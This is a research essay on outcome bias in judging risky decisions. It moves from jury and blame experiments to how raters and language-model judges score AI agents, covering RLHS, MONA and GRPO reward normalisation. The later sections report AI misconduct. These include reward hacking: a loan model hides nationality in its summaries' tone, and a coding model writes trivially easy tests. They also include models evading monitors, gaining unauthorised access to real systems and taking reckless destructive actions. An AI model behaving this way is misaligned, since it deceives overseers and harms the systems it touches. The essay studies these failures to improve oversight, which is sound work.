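Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure, and it may be all the judge needs. In the flood case, the precaution was worth its cost if the probability of a flood was above 10%. If careful estimates could run from 2% to 20%, a reasonable official could have decided either way, and the flood does not make the decision negligent. If they run from 15% to 40%, the official should have taken the precaution, even though nobody can say exactly how large the risk was.

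Sometimes the decision-maker could have narrowed the range cheaply. A city that could have commissioned a $5,000 survey before risking a $1,000,000 flood may be at fault for not doing so. The reviewer should then ask someone who doesn't know about the flood what the survey would probably have shown at the time.

### Showing how else events could have ended

People who hear only about a disaster may not think about how easily it might not have happened. Kneer and Skoczeń therefore gave some of their 321 participants both possible endings of the flood story and told them which one had occurred. Others read a single ending, as in the first experiment.

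Among participants who read a single ending, the outcome had an effect of 0.94 on blame and 1.22 on punishment. Among those who read both endings, these effects fell to 0.48 and 0.44, and the outcome no longer had a significant effect on probability, negligence or recklessness. The reduction was significant for punishment (p = .003) but not for blame (p = .066), although the reduction for blame became significant when Kneer and Skoczeń combined the flood and intersection stories. In the intersection story, reading both endings removed any significant effect on probability, negligence or blame, and reduced the effect on punishment from 1.45 to 0.91.

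This procedure requires almost no resources and works even when nobody knows the probability. But someone has to write the other ending, and that person can influence the result. A defence lawyer might describe grateful workers in beautiful new kitchens, while a prosecutor might describe a second flood that everyone narrowly escaped. The evidence should support the added ending, which should be about as detailed as the real one. People may also wrongly treat the two endings as equally probable, because the procedure doesn't show them how likely each one was.

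#### Why written reasons work better

Kamin and Rachlinski asked their jurors only to imagine other outcomes, which made almost no difference to the verdicts. They noted that participants had to do more in earlier experiments where the idea had worked. *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (Arkes, Faust and colleagues, 1988), a study of neuropsychological diagnoses, had participants state reasons why other outcomes might have occurred. Davies (1987) had participants list facts supporting various possible outcomes.

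The difference is probably in how much people have to think about the evidence. A juror can imagine another outcome in a second ("the river might not have flooded") without recalling any testimony, but writing down a reason requires finding one, such as the dock inspector's evidence that no boat had broken loose in winter for ten years. People trying to explain a flood tend to pass over facts like that, and having to use them makes it easier to see why a careful person might have expected no flood. A written answer also shows whether the juror did the task.

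This explanation is plausible, but Kamin and Rachlinski did not test written reasons, and results in legal settings have been mixed. Conklin describes a study of practising state judges in which coming up with explanations for other outcomes made no difference. In another study, mock jurors who ranked the likelihood of alternative outcomes showed less hindsight bias.

Conklin doubts courts would let lawyers set jurors a written exercise, and thinks it would take too long and confuse people. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest the court could build it into a special verdict form, which guides jurors through their decision in steps and could require them to write out alternatives. A hospital or company can add a question to its review form: "What facts known at the time suggested that this would end well?" Reviewers should answer it before they rate the decision, or they may look for reasons that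 fit their rating.

### Comparing cases side by side

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewing several cases together reduces outcome bias. Kneer and Skoczeń found that most people who read about a lucky and an unlucky farmer together blamed them equally. But in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found that comparing cases made people pay more attention to outcomes.

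Sezer and colleagues ran five experiments about people whose intentions did not match their results. One person meant to be fair but caused a bad result, and another was selfish but caused a good one. Some participants evaluated one of these people, and others evaluated both together. Those who evaluated both gave more weight to the results, although the researchers had expected the comparison to reduce outcome bias. The extra weight on results also affected how participants rewarded and punished people, and how much they valued dealing with them again. In another experiment, participants recommended how to divide funds between investment managers, and those who evaluated the managers separately were less influenced by outcomes.

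The two sets of experiments compared different things. Ms Russel and Ms Miller made the same decision, so anyone who saw both cases could tell that only luck separated them. Sezer and colleagues' pairs differed in both intentions and results. Results are usually easier to compare than intentions, so seeing the pairs together may have drawn attention to the results. The questions also differed. Sezer and colleagues asked about rewards, punishments and funding, and Kneer and Skoczeń also found that about half of people punish an unlucky person more even when they see both cases.

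Real reviews are more like Sezer and colleagues' experiments, because two real decisions are rarely identical. A manager who compares a failed project with a successful one may think she is comparing two decisions when she is mainly comparing two results. She could instead compare the failed project with an imagined version that succeeded, which is the same as showing the alternative ending.

If reviewers do have to compare different cases, they could discuss what each person knew and was trying to do before looking at the results. Sezer and colleagues found that people who saw two cases together were less biased if something drew their attention to the intentions before they learned the outcomes.

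Francesca Gino was one of the four researchers on this study, and doubts have arisen about the data in some of her other papers. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report who handled their data, the other three say that Gino did not collect the data for any of the five experiments. According to Ting Zhang, only Zhang and Ovul Sezer had access to the data files.

### Recording an estimate before learning the outcome

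Another idea is to have people estimate the probability before they learn the outcome, in the hope that they will stick to their estimate. Kneer and Skoczeń gave 175 participants the flood story without its ending and asked how likely a flood was. The participants then learned the ending and answered the usual questions, including the probability question again.

Making an early estimate helped only a little. The outcome effect was 0.57 for objective probability, 0.46 for negligence, 0.56 for blame and 0.83 for punishment. These were all lower than in the experiment without an early estimate, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. The effect on recklessness fell from 0.33 to 0.12, which could also be chance. In the intersection story, the effects on probability and negligence were no longer significant, but the effect on blame was larger with an early estimate (0.68) than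 without one (0.52).

Before the participants learned the outcome, the two groups gave similar estimates, as they should have. The problem arose when they estimated again afterward, because they were free to decide that their first estimate had been too low. A review that used only the first estimate would avoid this, but it would be a blind review.

Jurors can seldom make an early estimate because they usually hear about the harm as soon as the trial begins. Kneer and Skoczeń therefore consider the method hard to use in court.

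### Recklessness in the combined results

Kneer and Skoczeń combined the flood and intersection experiments to test whether each procedure reduced the outcome effect. The table gives the p-value for each comparison, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the procedure had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05.

| What participants rated | Expert's probability | Alternative ending | Side by side | Early estimate |
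|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective probability | .011 | .024 | .005 | .140 |
| Subjective probability | <.001 | <.001 | <.001 | .001 |
| Recklessness | .048 | .536 | .120 | .124 |
| Negligence | .009 | .004 | .002 | .101 |
| Blame | .027 | .009 | .007 | .337 |
| Punishment | .005 | <.001 | .002 | .015 |

The text of their article does not match these figures. According to the text, showing the alternative ending significantly reduced the outcome effect on every measure, with all p-values below .025. But the p-value for recklessness is .536, which is no evidence of a reduction. The p-values for the expert's probability are also described as all below .028, but the one for recklessness is .048.

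Reading the alternative ending had opposite effects in the two stories. In the flood story, it reduced the outcome's effect on recklessness ratings. In the intersection story, that effect was 0.42 among people who read both endings, compared with 0.05 among people who read only one. Kneer and Skoczeń suspect that this is an oddity in the data. It may be, but someone choosing a procedure cannot assume that the flood result is typical. Recklessness ratings also had less room to improve, because the outcome affected them least to begin with.

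The result for the expert's probability is only just significant. The table contains 24 comparisons, and about one in 20 would have a p-value below .05 by chance even if none of the procedures worked. The result is therefore weak evidence that an expert's figure makes people better at judging whether someone was aware of a risk.

Both procedures are better supported as ways to correct estimates of how large the risk was. Those estimates still matter because recklessness requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk. To decide whether the person was aware of the risk, a reviewer needs evidence from before the outcome, such as emails, warnings and the person's own notes.

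### Warnings and instructions

Courts most often use the easiest procedure, which is to tell jurors not to use hindsight. In the drawbridge trial, 25 of the 51 jurors heard extra instructions of this kind. The judge described the flood and then, before the witnesses testified, asked them to consider how events could have turned out differently. The city's lawyer asked them to imagine there had been no flood and think of the money wasted on an operator sitting in a booth all winter. At the end, the judge reminded them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and told them to explore the other possible outcomes before deciding on a probability.

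Of the jurors who heard the longer instructions, 14 (56.0%) found the city liable, compared with 15 of the 26 (57.7%) who heard only the ordinary ones. The ordinary instructions already told jurors to use only the information available when the city made its decision. The longer ones made no noticeable difference, but the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a reduction of more than 20 points.

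Kamin and Rachlinski suggest the jurors may have missed or ignored the instructions. They also list approaches that had failed in earlier research, such as urging people to try harder, rewarding unbiased answers and warning people about the bias. The Jury Expert describes a similar failure in a study by Hastie and colleagues (1999) about a railroad that kept running trains despite an order to stop. Of the people who judged the case in advance, 33% thought the railroad should have to stop. Of those who judged it after a crash and a toxic spill, 67% called the decision to continue negligent, despite instructions to set the outcome aside.

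Some warnings have reduced hindsight bias. Conklin describes a study by Clarkson and colleagues (2002) in which mock jurors judged an auditor. A short explanation of the bias had no effect, but a longer one reduced it. The longer explanation gave examples of things the auditor could not have known, such as a deepening recession, and told jurors that using them would be "inappropriate and unfair". Telling jurors which facts to ignore may help more than describing the bias in general, though the stronger wording could also explain the result.

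Pitera (2006), a trial consultant, reports that fewer jurors in her mock trials found negligence when the defence kept returning to the period before the accident, offered another plausible outcome and pointed out what nobody could have foreseen. She gives no figures, and her company sells this kind of advice to lawyers, so the report is weak evidence.

Conklin argues that most warnings come too late, after jurors have learned the facts. He recruited 132 people online and gave each one of two cases. In one, a speaker at a political rally urged the crowd to use "any means necessary", and supporters killed two congressmen the next day. In the other, a student jumped out at his roommate with a fake gun and gave the roommate's grandfather a heart attack. Before reading the case, half read a warning that people tend to overestimate how likely an event was once they know it happened. Those who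 read it put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for those who had no warning.

A 14-point reduction is large for such a simple procedure, but it may not be a reduction in bias. The warning told people that estimates tend to be too high, so they may simply have given lower numbers, whatever they thought of the evidence. Conklin had no group that estimated the risk without knowing about the injury. The warning would have removed the bias if such a group had estimated 42%, but if it had estimated 55%, the warning would have made accurate people underestimate the danger. A jury that heard it might then excuse a defendant who was reckless.

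## What people who rate AI behaviour should be shown

People who rate the risky decisions of AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running commands or sending emails, should first see only what the agent did and what it could have known. They also need a risk estimate that the agent has not influenced, and they should learn the outcome only after committing to a score. Research on AI training supports parts of this arrangement, but no published experiment seems to have tested the whole arrangement.

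Hiding what happened from raters prevents outcome bias, but they then have to predict the outcome, often from a record in which the agent explains its own actions. If the agent writes that a change to a company's accounts is safe and reversible, a rater with ten minutes and no access to the accounts may have to accept that claim. Training then rewards explanations that persuade raters, whether or not they are true.

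### Showing raters simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that raters should be shown the consequences of a chatbot's advice. Users usually rate a chatbot at the end of a conversation, so their ratings depend on what they expect to happen next, and the chatbot has just influenced those expectations. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what the user does with the advice and what follows, and the rater sees this before scoring the conversation.

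Suppose a television has a 20% chance of having the 8K resolution a customer needs. A suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If a chatbot is honest about the odds, the customer expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 from buying the television, so they buy nothing. If the chatbot exaggerates and the customer believes the chance is 95%, the expected value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A customer who rates the chatbot at this point, based on the value they expect, will score exaggeration higher than honesty.

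If customers instead rate the chatbot after a simulated purchase, four in five will have found the television unsuitable. The average score for exaggerating is then −0.6, compared with 0 for honesty. The chatbot can change what the customer expects but not the television's resolution, so it no longer gains from exaggerating.

This works only if the chatbot's claims do not influence the simulated facts. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The simulator can still make mistakes, but the chatbot cannot use its claims to exploit them.

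#### The marketplace experiment

In the main experiment, a customer chose between three products of the same type, such as televisions or laptops. Each product had a price and eight other features, some of which were unspecified. The chatbot could see all this information, while the customer had to ask for it. The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions also wanted the lowest price.

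A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who talked to the chatbots of two stores and chose the store that had given better service. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train each smaller model that served as the chatbot. In one condition, the simulated customer compared the stores straight after the conversations. In another, called partial hindsight, it first bought a product and learned whether the product met its requirement.

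Liang and colleagues then measured how well the customer had actually done, which they call true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product does not meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 when a suitable television is available for $1,438 scores 0.77.

The table gives the results for one of the chatbots, Llama-2-7B. The researchers trained it in two ways: PPO, which uses a separate reward model, and DPO, which learns from the comparisons directly.

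| Training method | When the simulated customer compared the stores | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Straight after the conversations | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | With partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Straight after the conversations | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | With partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. In one conversation, a customer bought a $1,010 television after the chatbot said it had 8K resolution, although the chatbot's information did not specify the resolution.

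The researchers also had 200 people use chatbots based on another model, Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other trained with hindsight. Straight after the conversation, people rated them almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once people learned whether their purchases met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to keep or return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

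#### Limits of the marketplace evidence

People tested the finished chatbots, but a language model gave the feedback used to train them. In a separate check, the language model preferred the same store as most human participants in all ten scenarios. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true agreement rate as low as about 70%.

The experiment also did not have anyone judge whether a risk was reckless. The chatbot could see the product information, so when a customer bought an unsuitable television, bad advice was the most likely explanation and the outcome was fair evidence about the chatbot's conduct. We cannot tell from the marketplace results whether raters would punish an agent for a sensible risk that turned out badly.

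A good outcome can also hide bad advice. One chatbot trained with partial hindsight told a customer who wanted adjustable racks at the lowest price that only a $950 dishwasher, out of three, had them. Another dishwasher with adjustable racks cost $770. The customer learned only that the $950 dishwasher had the racks, so they couldn't tell from the outcome that the chatbot had left out a better option.

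### Approving actions before anyone knows the results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues for judging actions by foresight to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for later rewards, so an agent can learn to use early actions to rig later scores, possibly in ways that no rater understands.

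Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). If r is the immediate reward for each step, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose its action at step i to maximise

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

leaving aside any discount for later rewards. MONA replaces all the later rewards with an approval score, a:

rᵢ + aᵢ.

An overseer sets the approval score by predicting how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

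The researchers tested this with a language model that handled loan applications. It rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A model that secretly passed on the nationality would therefore score higher.

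Ordinary reinforcement learning trained the model to do this. When the researchers changed a Welsh applicant into an English one with the same finances, the model described those finances more sceptically. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged anything. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality made little difference to its decisions.

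In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which its poor programs passed. The model trained with MONA earned a lower training score but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

MONA's approval score is a judgment made before the outcome is known, as a finding of recklessness requires. An overseer who has not seen the result cannot excuse a reckless action because it worked. But the results from Farquhar and colleagues are evidence about what agents learn. They don't show how fairly people judge risks, because the study was not about outcome bias and the approval in its experiments came from language models and other automatic methods.

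#### What foresight misses

Judging by foresight can penalise good actions that the overseer does not understand. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would struggle to learn such a move. They do not recommend the method for today's systems and propose it mainly for much more capable ones.

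The agent can still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. Farquhar and colleagues add that this kind of reward hacking can become more likely when the agent is allowed to explain its action before the overseer scores it. RLHS addresses a similar problem.

Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless prefer foresight to simulated hindsight. In another version of the loan experiment, they based the approval score on how well a second, unchanging model did when it finished the task. The first model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, and the second model used that information. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and that developers should use other methods to stop agents from misleading overseers.

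### Many simulated outcomes instead of one

Showing raters many simulated outcomes at once can partly reconcile the two proposals. This is an inference from the two sets of experiments, and neither team tested it.

Simulation is useful because it gives raters information about the consequences that does not come from the agent. But raters can learn little about how risky an action was from one simulated outcome. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of destroying a database. If 100 raters each see one simulated outcome, about 98 will see a success and two will see a disaster, but none will learn that the risk was 2%. A rater who sees a summary of 1,000 simulations, about 20 of which end in disaster, will have a good idea of the risk and no single outcome to react to.

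Raters need to know the odds before they score an action. Averaging the scores of raters who each saw one outcome would not correct for outcome bias. If a risky action ends in disaster 2% of the time, and raters give it 5 out of 5 after every success and 1 after every disaster, its average score is 4.92. An agent that pauses to make a backup could score lower than that just because some raters dislike the delay.

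Estimating the risk of a rare harm requires many simulations. If the risk is 2%, ten simulations have an 82% chance of including no disasters, and 100 simulations have a 13% chance. A set of 1,000 will usually include between 11 and 29 disasters. If the simulator is too crude to estimate such a small risk, an independent expert's range may be more useful, for the reasons given in the previous section.

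The loan experiment suggests a risk in this approach. Farquhar and colleagues rank approval based on simulated outcomes as less safe than approval based on the overseer's own predictions. If good simulated results alone earn a high score, an agent may learn to produce them in ways that nobody understands. Raters should therefore use the simulations to estimate the risk, but approve an action only if they can also see why it makes sense. This would reduce the danger but not remove it, because an agent could still benefit from making its actions look safe in the simulator.

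The simulator should also use only information that was available before the action. If developers build it after a failure and include the fault that caused the failure, its estimate will be biased by hindsight too.

#### Repeating the agent's decision

Developers can also rerun the agent from the same point to see what else it might have done. Anthropic did this in its 2026 assessment of incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. One model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the record, it usually continued attacking. Anthropic concluded that stopping may have been a "lucky outcome".

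Simulating an action's consequences shows how dangerous it was, and repeating the decision shows how often the agent would choose that action. A rater who sees only one record could be misled about both.

### A two-stage rating form

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its customer records to a new database while the old one is in use. Nobody has tested whether the backup works. The agent starts the migration anyway, with a 2% chance of losing data worth $500,000. The expected loss is

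0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000.

Making and testing a new backup would have cost $100. Assuming the backup would have prevented the loss, Hand's formula favours making it if the probability of the loss was above $100 ÷ $500,000, or 0.02%. The risk would have to be 100 times smaller for skipping the backup to be reasonable, so the rater does not need a precise estimate.

But the migration will succeed 98 times out of 100, and in those cases a rater who sees the whole record will see a quick, cheap and successful job. An adapted version of the two-stage review from the previous section can keep this from affecting the score.

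#### Before the outcome

In the first stage, the rater sees the record up to and including the command that starts the migration. This part of the record contains the company's instructions, the files the agent opened and the results of its earlier commands. The software hides everything that happened later, including the agent's final report. The rater then answers three questions.

| Question | Example answer |
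|---|---|
| How likely was data loss, given what the agent knew or could easily have checked? | About 2%, and probably between 0.5% and 5%. |
| How well justified was the risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully)? | 1. A $100 backup would have avoided an expected loss of $10,000. |
| How strong is the evidence that the agent was aware of the risk, from 1 (none) to 5 (conclusive)? | 4. Its notes mention that nobody had tested the backup. |

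The third question separates recklessness from negligence. An agent that noted that the backup was untested and continued was reckless, while one that never checked was negligent. Both deserve a low score for justification, but the negligent agent has to learn to look for dangers, and the reckless one has to learn to act on the dangers it finds.

The agent's notes can help the rater answer the third question, but they can also distort the answer to the first. The rater should therefore estimate the probability from the files and command results before reading the agent's reasoning.

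Anthropic's assessment supports this order. One of its models repeatedly wrote that it was working in a simulation while connected to the real internet. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the result of each command without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system. The model's written reasoning also misled an automated monitor. Anthropic acknowledged that its first report had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs.

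Developers can look for other evidence of awareness by changing the record and running the agent again. If the agent still starts the migration after reading that the backup is broken, a mistaken belief that the backup works cannot explain its behaviour. Developers can also examine the model's internal activity, which can reveal awareness that a rater could not discover from the written record alone. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that such analyses indicate the model is aware, while taking reckless or destructive actions, that they are transgressive.

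#### After the outcome

Once the rater has answered, the software locks the scores and shows what happened. As in the human version of the review, only a new fact about what the agent knew or could have known justifies changing the scores.

| What the rater learns | Can the scores change? |
|---|---|
| The migration succeeded. | No. The rater already knew that it probably would. |
| The migration failed and the company lost $500,000 of data. | No. The rater already knew that this could happen. |
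| A hardware fault that nobody could have detected caused the failure. | No. The agent could not have known about it. |
| The software's manual warned that this kind of migration often fails. | Yes. The agent could have read the manual, so the probability should be higher. |
| An engineer had tested the backup that morning and told the agent. | Yes. The risk was much lower than the rater thought, and the agent knew this. |

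The form should keep the original and revised scores and the reason for each change. A supervisor can then check whether raters are citing real discoveries or looking for excuses to mark down failures.

The outcome can still bias ratings when the evidence shown to raters is accurate. Companies usually investigate failures more thoroughly than successes, so they are more likely to discover that an agent ignored a warning in the manual if its migration failed. An agent that ignored the same warning and got lucky keeps its higher score. To prevent this, the company could investigate a random sample of successful migrations just as thoroughly.

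Choosing where to cut off the record can cause a similar problem. Someone who knows the migration failed will naturally cut the record just before the migration started, which shows the rater where to look for a mistake. The software could instead stop at every command that is hard to reverse, whether the task succeeded or failed.

The rule against changing a score because of the outcome alone discards a little evidence, because a rater who is unsure of the risk should raise their estimate of it slightly after a failure. That makes no difference here, because the rater's whole range of estimates is already far above the break-even probability of 0.02%. The rule would be harder to defend if the agent's records were so incomplete that the failure was one of the few clues to what it had done.

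#### When a careful migration fails

Now suppose the agent made a new backup, checked that it could restore the data and practised the migration on a copy. During the real migration, two unrelated hardware faults destroyed both the database and the backup. The company again lost $500,000.

If the chance of this was 1 in 100,000, the expected loss was $5, so another $100 backup in a different location would not have been worth the cost. In the first stage, the rater would probably give the decision 5 for justification, and the loss is no reason to lower that rating. If the company later finds that the agent had ignored an alert about the hardware, the rater can reconsider.

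A rater who saw only the results would treat the careful agent and the one that skipped the backup as equally bad. A low score for the careful agent would also lead developers to look for a flaw in its judgment when the problem was in the hardware.

### Instructions for language-model judges

Some researchers already tell language-model judges to separate decisions from their outcomes. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) wrote a rubric for a judge that reads the record of an agent's actions and scores its safety from 1 (severely unsafe) to 5 (safe). The judge must consider separately whether the agent followed safe decision-making patterns and whether its actions caused or risked harm. The rubric warns about outcome bias by name and includes the rules that "a lucky outcome does not redeem an unsafe process" and that an unlucky outcome does not condemn a sound one.

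The score descriptions partly undermine this rule. The signs of a score of 2 include causing data loss, and the signs of a 1 include irreversible harm to data. The signs of a 4 include making a minor unsupported assumption "that happened to be correct".

Suppose a judge uses these descriptions to score the agent that relied on an untested backup. If the migration succeeds, the judge might treat the backup as a minor assumption that happened to be correct and give a 4. If the migration fails, the judge might give a 1 or 2 for the same decision. The careful agent whose backup was destroyed could also get a 1, because its actions ended in irreversible harm to data.

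A judge that follows the general rule could avoid these results. The rubric also allows a 2 when an agent narrowly avoids harm through luck, and it covers how reversible the agent's actions were and how the agent responded to uncertainty. But the judge must decide which instruction takes priority. It also sees the outcome and is told not to rely on it, and such instructions have usually failed with people.

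Nöther and colleagues could make the rubric more consistent by defining each score by the risk taken instead of the harm caused. For example, "caused data loss" could become "took an action with a substantial and avoidable risk of data loss". The judge could record any actual harm in a separate field for use in incident reports, without affecting the safety score.

### What Anthropic means by reckless

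Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks published in April, discusses reckless actions by agents. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a page of notes on the card, Anthropic uses "reckless" as shorthand for ignoring safety constraints that are explicit or common sense. In its later assessment of security incidents, Anthropic describes recklessness as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

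Neither definition matches the legal one. An agent that never noticed an obvious danger could count as ignoring a common-sense constraint, but in law this would be negligence rather than recklessness. Nor does either definition explicitly weigh the risk against the benefits and the burden of precautions. Calling a model's behaviour reckless under these definitions therefore does not imply that the model knew about a substantial risk, or that anyone assessed whether the risk was justified.

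One advantage of the definitions for rating is that an agent can meet them without causing any damage. Starting the migration with an untested backup ignores a common-sense precaution even if the company loses no data.

*Claude Code*, another page of notes on the April card, describes a test of how often Anthropic's models take destructive actions, such as deleting files or stopping jobs without permission. The researchers took records of real sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut each one off just before that action, and had two models continue from there. A language-model judge then assessed whether the new action was destructive. This is similar to the first stage of the rating form, because the judge assesses what the agent does at the moment of decision.

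In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that "reckless and destructive actions" were substantially less common than with Opus 4.7. Reckless actions are often destructive, but an action can be one without the other. Deleting a temporary file is destructive but may be sensible. Starting a migration without a tested backup is reckless, even though it usually destroys nothing, and a judge that looks only for destructive actions could approve it. A test built from sessions in which a model visibly destroyed something would also tend to leave out reckless actions that happened to end well.

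## What rewards based on outcomes teach an AI about risk

Rewarding an AI system for its results can teach it which risks are worth taking, even though the reward is often unfair to individual decisions. This works only if the penalty for harm is large enough, rare harms occur often enough in training for the system to learn from them, and the training method preserves the size of the penalty. One widely used method does not preserve it and can encourage an action whose average result is bad.

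### Outcome-based rewards and strict liability

A juror who calls Frank reckless because a child died misjudges his decision. A reward of −100 after an accident is a penalty for the harm rather than a judgment of that decision, and Frank would receive it however well he drove.

Courts set such a price under strict liability, a rule they apply mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. Whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, careful or not. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, argued that this gives people good incentives, and Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the reasoning in a simple model. A driver spends x on care, the probability of an accident is p(x), and an accident does h of harm. The total expected cost to everyone is

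x + p(x) × h.

A driver who must pay h after every accident expects to bear exactly this cost. So the level of care that is cheapest for the driver is also best for everyone, even though some drivers will pay after doing nothing wrong.

Under strict liability, a court only has to observe the harm, while under a negligence rule it also has to judge how careful the driver was. Process-based rewards resemble the negligence rule because someone has to know which steps were right. Strict liability also encourages drivers to take precautions that nobody can observe, such as checking the mirror often.

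The two rules also differ in how much risky activity they allow. Under the negligence rule, a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to make a trip. Likewise, an agent that earns full marks for every well-prepared database migration has no reason to ask whether the company needs the migration.

Unlike Shavell's driver, who knows how likely an accident is at each level of care, an AI system often has to learn this from its own attempts. If an action has a 1% chance of disaster, 100 attempts will all avoid disaster about 37% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, developers need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

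### Harm that costs the system too little

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. The safe one always pays 0.8. The risky one usually pays 1, but 1% of the time it causes a disaster and pays −100. Its average reward is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

so the safe action is better by 0.81.

Many scoring scales don't allow a penalty of 100. If the worst possible score is −1, the risky action averages 0.98, which is higher than the safe action's 0.80. The safe action scores better only if the penalty exceeds 19, because 0.99 − 0.01 × 19 = 0.80. Shavell similarly concludes that people take too little care when courts cap damages or when they cannot afford to pay for the harm they might cause. An agent is in a similar position if it scores 0 both for destroying a database and for leaving a task unfinished.

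Harm can also go unnoticed. If developers detect only one disaster in ten and reward the other nine as successes, the risky action averages 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899, which again beats 0.8. Shavell's remedy is to divide the penalty by the probability of detection, which here raises it to 1,000 and brings the average back down to about zero. But the agent then gains about ten times as much from hiding a disaster, so the larger penalty can backfire if the agent controls the logs.

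### How dividing by the standard deviation can favour risk

The training method can remove the effect of even the right penalty. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has a model attempt the same task several times. It calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

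Consider a group of eight attempts, four risky and four safe. The chance that all four risky attempts succeed is 0.99⁴, or about 96%. The group average is then

(4 × 1 + 4 × 0.8) ÷ 8 = 0.9.

Each risky attempt scores 0.1 above the average and each safe one 0.1 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, which is also 0.1, turns them into +1 and −1.

In about 3.9% of groups, one risky attempt ends in disaster. The average falls to

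(3 × 1 − 100 + 4 × 0.8) ÷ 8 = −11.725.

The disaster is 88.275 below this average, each successful risky attempt is 12.725 above it, and each safe attempt is 12.525 above it. The four risky attempts average −12.525. The standard deviation is now 33.36, and dividing by it shrinks their average to −0.375.

| Disasters among the four risky attempts | Share of groups | Average risky attempt, after subtracting the group average | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
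|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.06% | +0.10 | +1.00 |
| One | 3.88% | −12.53 | −0.38 |
| Two or more | 0.06% | −25.2 | −0.58 |
| All groups | 100% | **−0.405** | **+0.95** |

The bottom row weights each result by how often it occurs. Subtracting the average leaves a signal of −0.405, which discourages risk because the rare disasters outweigh the many small gains. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes the signal favor risk, because it raises a gain of 0.1 in an ordinary group to 1 and shrinks the disaster from 88 points below average to −2.65.

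After this division, no attempt in a group of eight can score below −√7, or about −2.65, so the division caps the penalty for a disaster, however large the loss. If the disaster's reward were −10,000 instead of −100, the signal without division would fall from −0.405 to about −50, but the signal with division would stay at +0.95.

The division also raises how dangerous an action must be before training discourages it. With a penalty of 100, the safe action has the higher average reward whenever the chance of disaster is above about 0.2%. After division, the signal in this group reinforces the risky action until the chance reaches about 25%.

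The problem can grow as training continues. Once the agent takes the risk in seven of eight attempts, the one safe attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 in every group without a disaster, which is about 93% of groups. If the agent stops trying the safe action, the groups no longer contain a safe attempt to compare the risky ones with.

GRPO does not always favour risk. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) argues that an action that only adds a chance of failure should get a negative advantage on average. This is correct, because such an action wins less often than its alternatives. For GRPO to favour a risky action, the action must usually do slightly better than its alternatives and occasionally do much worse. Skipping a backup is an example, since it saves a little time almost every time.

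### Research on the lost penalty

If seven attempts in a group of eight earn the same reward and one earns slightly more, the better attempt gets the same advantage however small the difference is, according to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026). With two attempts, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026). A risky attempt that earns more than a safe one in 99% of pairs would therefore get an advantage of +1 in those pairs and −1 in the rest, for an average of +0.98.

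*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division changes what the model learns to maximise as well as how fast it learns. On pass-or-fail tasks, the division gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest ones. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, leaves out the division and weights every improvement in the success rate equally.

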